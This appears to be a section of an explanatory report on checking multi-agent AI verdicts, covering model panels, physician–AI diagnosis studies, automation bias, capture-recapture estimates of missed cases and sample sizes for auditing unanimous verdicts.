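These results are compatible with Liu's because they use a different comparison. Mixed panels tend to beat repeated answers from one model. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two varied agents outperformed 16 identical ones, and the estimation study described earlier found a smaller gain from mixed teams. Beating the panel's best member is harder, and Liu acknowledges that voting may not achieve this when the members differ greatly in strength. But a company may not know in advance which model is best, and a panel's disagreements show which questions need more work. Liu saved money by asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagreed, which gave 95.6% accuracy on the 500 competition problems with an average of 2.2 answers per problem.

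Chen shows that mixing models has a limit, because a system that returns one of its members' answers can't be right when every member is wrong. In Chen's pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

### Adding a person

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the right one, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. A physician and a model also made the same wrong first choice less often than two models did. Adding a physician's diagnoses to a model's improved accuracy for every model, although most of the models alone were more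 accurate than the average physician.

Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and a person may add less to a newer one. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians on 40 cases. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, the model was right on every case that most physicians in either group got right. The model alone was right on 13 others, and everyone missed four. Rare diseases favour a model trained on a very wide range of text, and written cases don't let a physician examine the patient, so people may add more elsewhere.

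A person reviewing the agents' work should answer the question before seeing their conclusion, because someone who sees it first may simply follow it. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, even though all had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Experience offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they saw was right and 46% when it was wrong.

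### Estimating what every agent missed

A company that investigates only the suppliers its agents flag learns how many were false alarms, but not how many failing suppliers all the agents missed. Chang and Zhang illustrate this with the imaginary conference mentioned earlier, where three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The reviewers' *precision*, the share of passed papers that the experts accept, is 60%. Their *recall*, the share of all acceptable papers that they pass, could be anywhere from 13% to 100%, because the experts haven't read the other 800 papers and might accept all or none of them.

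The overlap between the reviewers' finds narrows that range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone found 30, each pair found another 6, and all three found the remaining 12. Consider only the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 missed. Reviewer 2 found 36 of these, and reviewer 1 found 6 of those 36, or one in six. If the two work independently, reviewer 1 should have found about one in six of all the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 missed. Reviewer 1 found 36, so there should be about 216 altogether. Reviewers 1 and 2 found 66 of them between them, which leaves

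30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150

that nobody found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals they catch a second time.

The estimate of 150 missed papers is a minimum if the reviewers' finds are positively dependent, meaning that among the acceptable papers reviewer 3 missed, reviewer 2 is at least as likely to pass those reviewer 1 passed as those reviewer 1 did not. Reviewers who favour the same obvious strengths will overlap more than independent ones, which makes the estimate too low. With at least 150 missed, recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. The assumption can fail if the reviewers specialise. If one looks for good biology papers and another for good physics papers, they will overlap very little even if neither misses any in their own field.

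Suppose the conference can pay for 200 more expert reviews. It could add a fourth AI reviewer, but if that reviewer is interchangeable with the original three, it should add at most 30 acceptable papers. Each of the original three found 30 acceptable papers that the other two missed, so the fourth should also find 30 that the first two missed. Only the papers among these that the third reviewer also missed would be new. A different kind of reviewer could add more.

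Alternatively, the experts could read a random sample of the 800 papers that no reviewer passed. A sample of 192 is enough to estimate the number missed to within 50 papers (5% of the full 1,000) with 95% confidence. If the experts accept 36 of the 192, the estimate is 36/192 × 800 = 150 missed papers, with a range of 100 to 200.

If the overlap calculation is right, the audit should find at least 36 acceptable papers on average, more than the fourth reviewer could add. The audit would use nearly the whole budget, while the fourth reviewer would need expert reviews only for its new nominations. But the audit is the only one of these methods that needs no assumptions about the reviewers, and its sample doesn't have to grow as reviewers are added. If the experts accepted far fewer than 36, the conference would learn that its reviewers' finds were not positively dependent.

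### Checking unanimous verdicts

Unanimous verdicts can be wrong surprisingly often, which matters because companies may be tempted to act on them without checking. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers from one small model to each question in a set of medical exam questions. The answers were unanimous on 746 questions and wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

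A company can measure how often its own agents' unanimous verdicts are wrong by checking a random sample of them every month or quarter. The checkers should work out the right answers from evidence the agents didn't use, before seeing the verdicts. If unanimous verdicts are wrong at a rate *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 4.9% for a rate of 1% and a sample of 300, so finding no errors in 300 verdicts puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

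| Errors found | Verdicts checked | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A much smaller sample is enough to detect a poor panel. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, so a sample of 30 of those verdicts would contain at least one error 94% of the time.

The company should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the limit too low. It should also take separate samples of "default" and "no default" verdicts, and of suppliers that publish very little, because the agents can often be wrong in one group even when their average error rate is low. The result holds only for similar cases and unchanged agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring error correlations again after every model update,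 and the company should repeat this check then too.

Sampling gives the error rate for a group of verdicts. To test a single verdict, Wang and colleagues searched for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer and had the model answer eight more times with those documents in view. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence of correctness, because the model also kept most of its wrong answers.

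### Signs that the procedure has failed

Any of the following is a reason to stop relying on the current discount and measure the agents' errors again:

- Confidence rises as the company adds agents, but accuracy on checked cases doesn't.
- Verdicts with a stated probability of 90% turn out to be right much less often than that, or 95% intervals miss the true figure much more than one time in 20.
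- Unanimous verdicts are wrong more often than the combined estimate implies.
- Agents with no recorded source in common make the same unusual mistake.
- Disagreement almost disappears after a change, such as a new shared memory, without any gain in accuracy.
- Reviewers who see the agents' verdicts almost never overrule them, while reviewers who answer first often disagree.
- Random checks of cases that no agent flagged find many that the agents should have caught.
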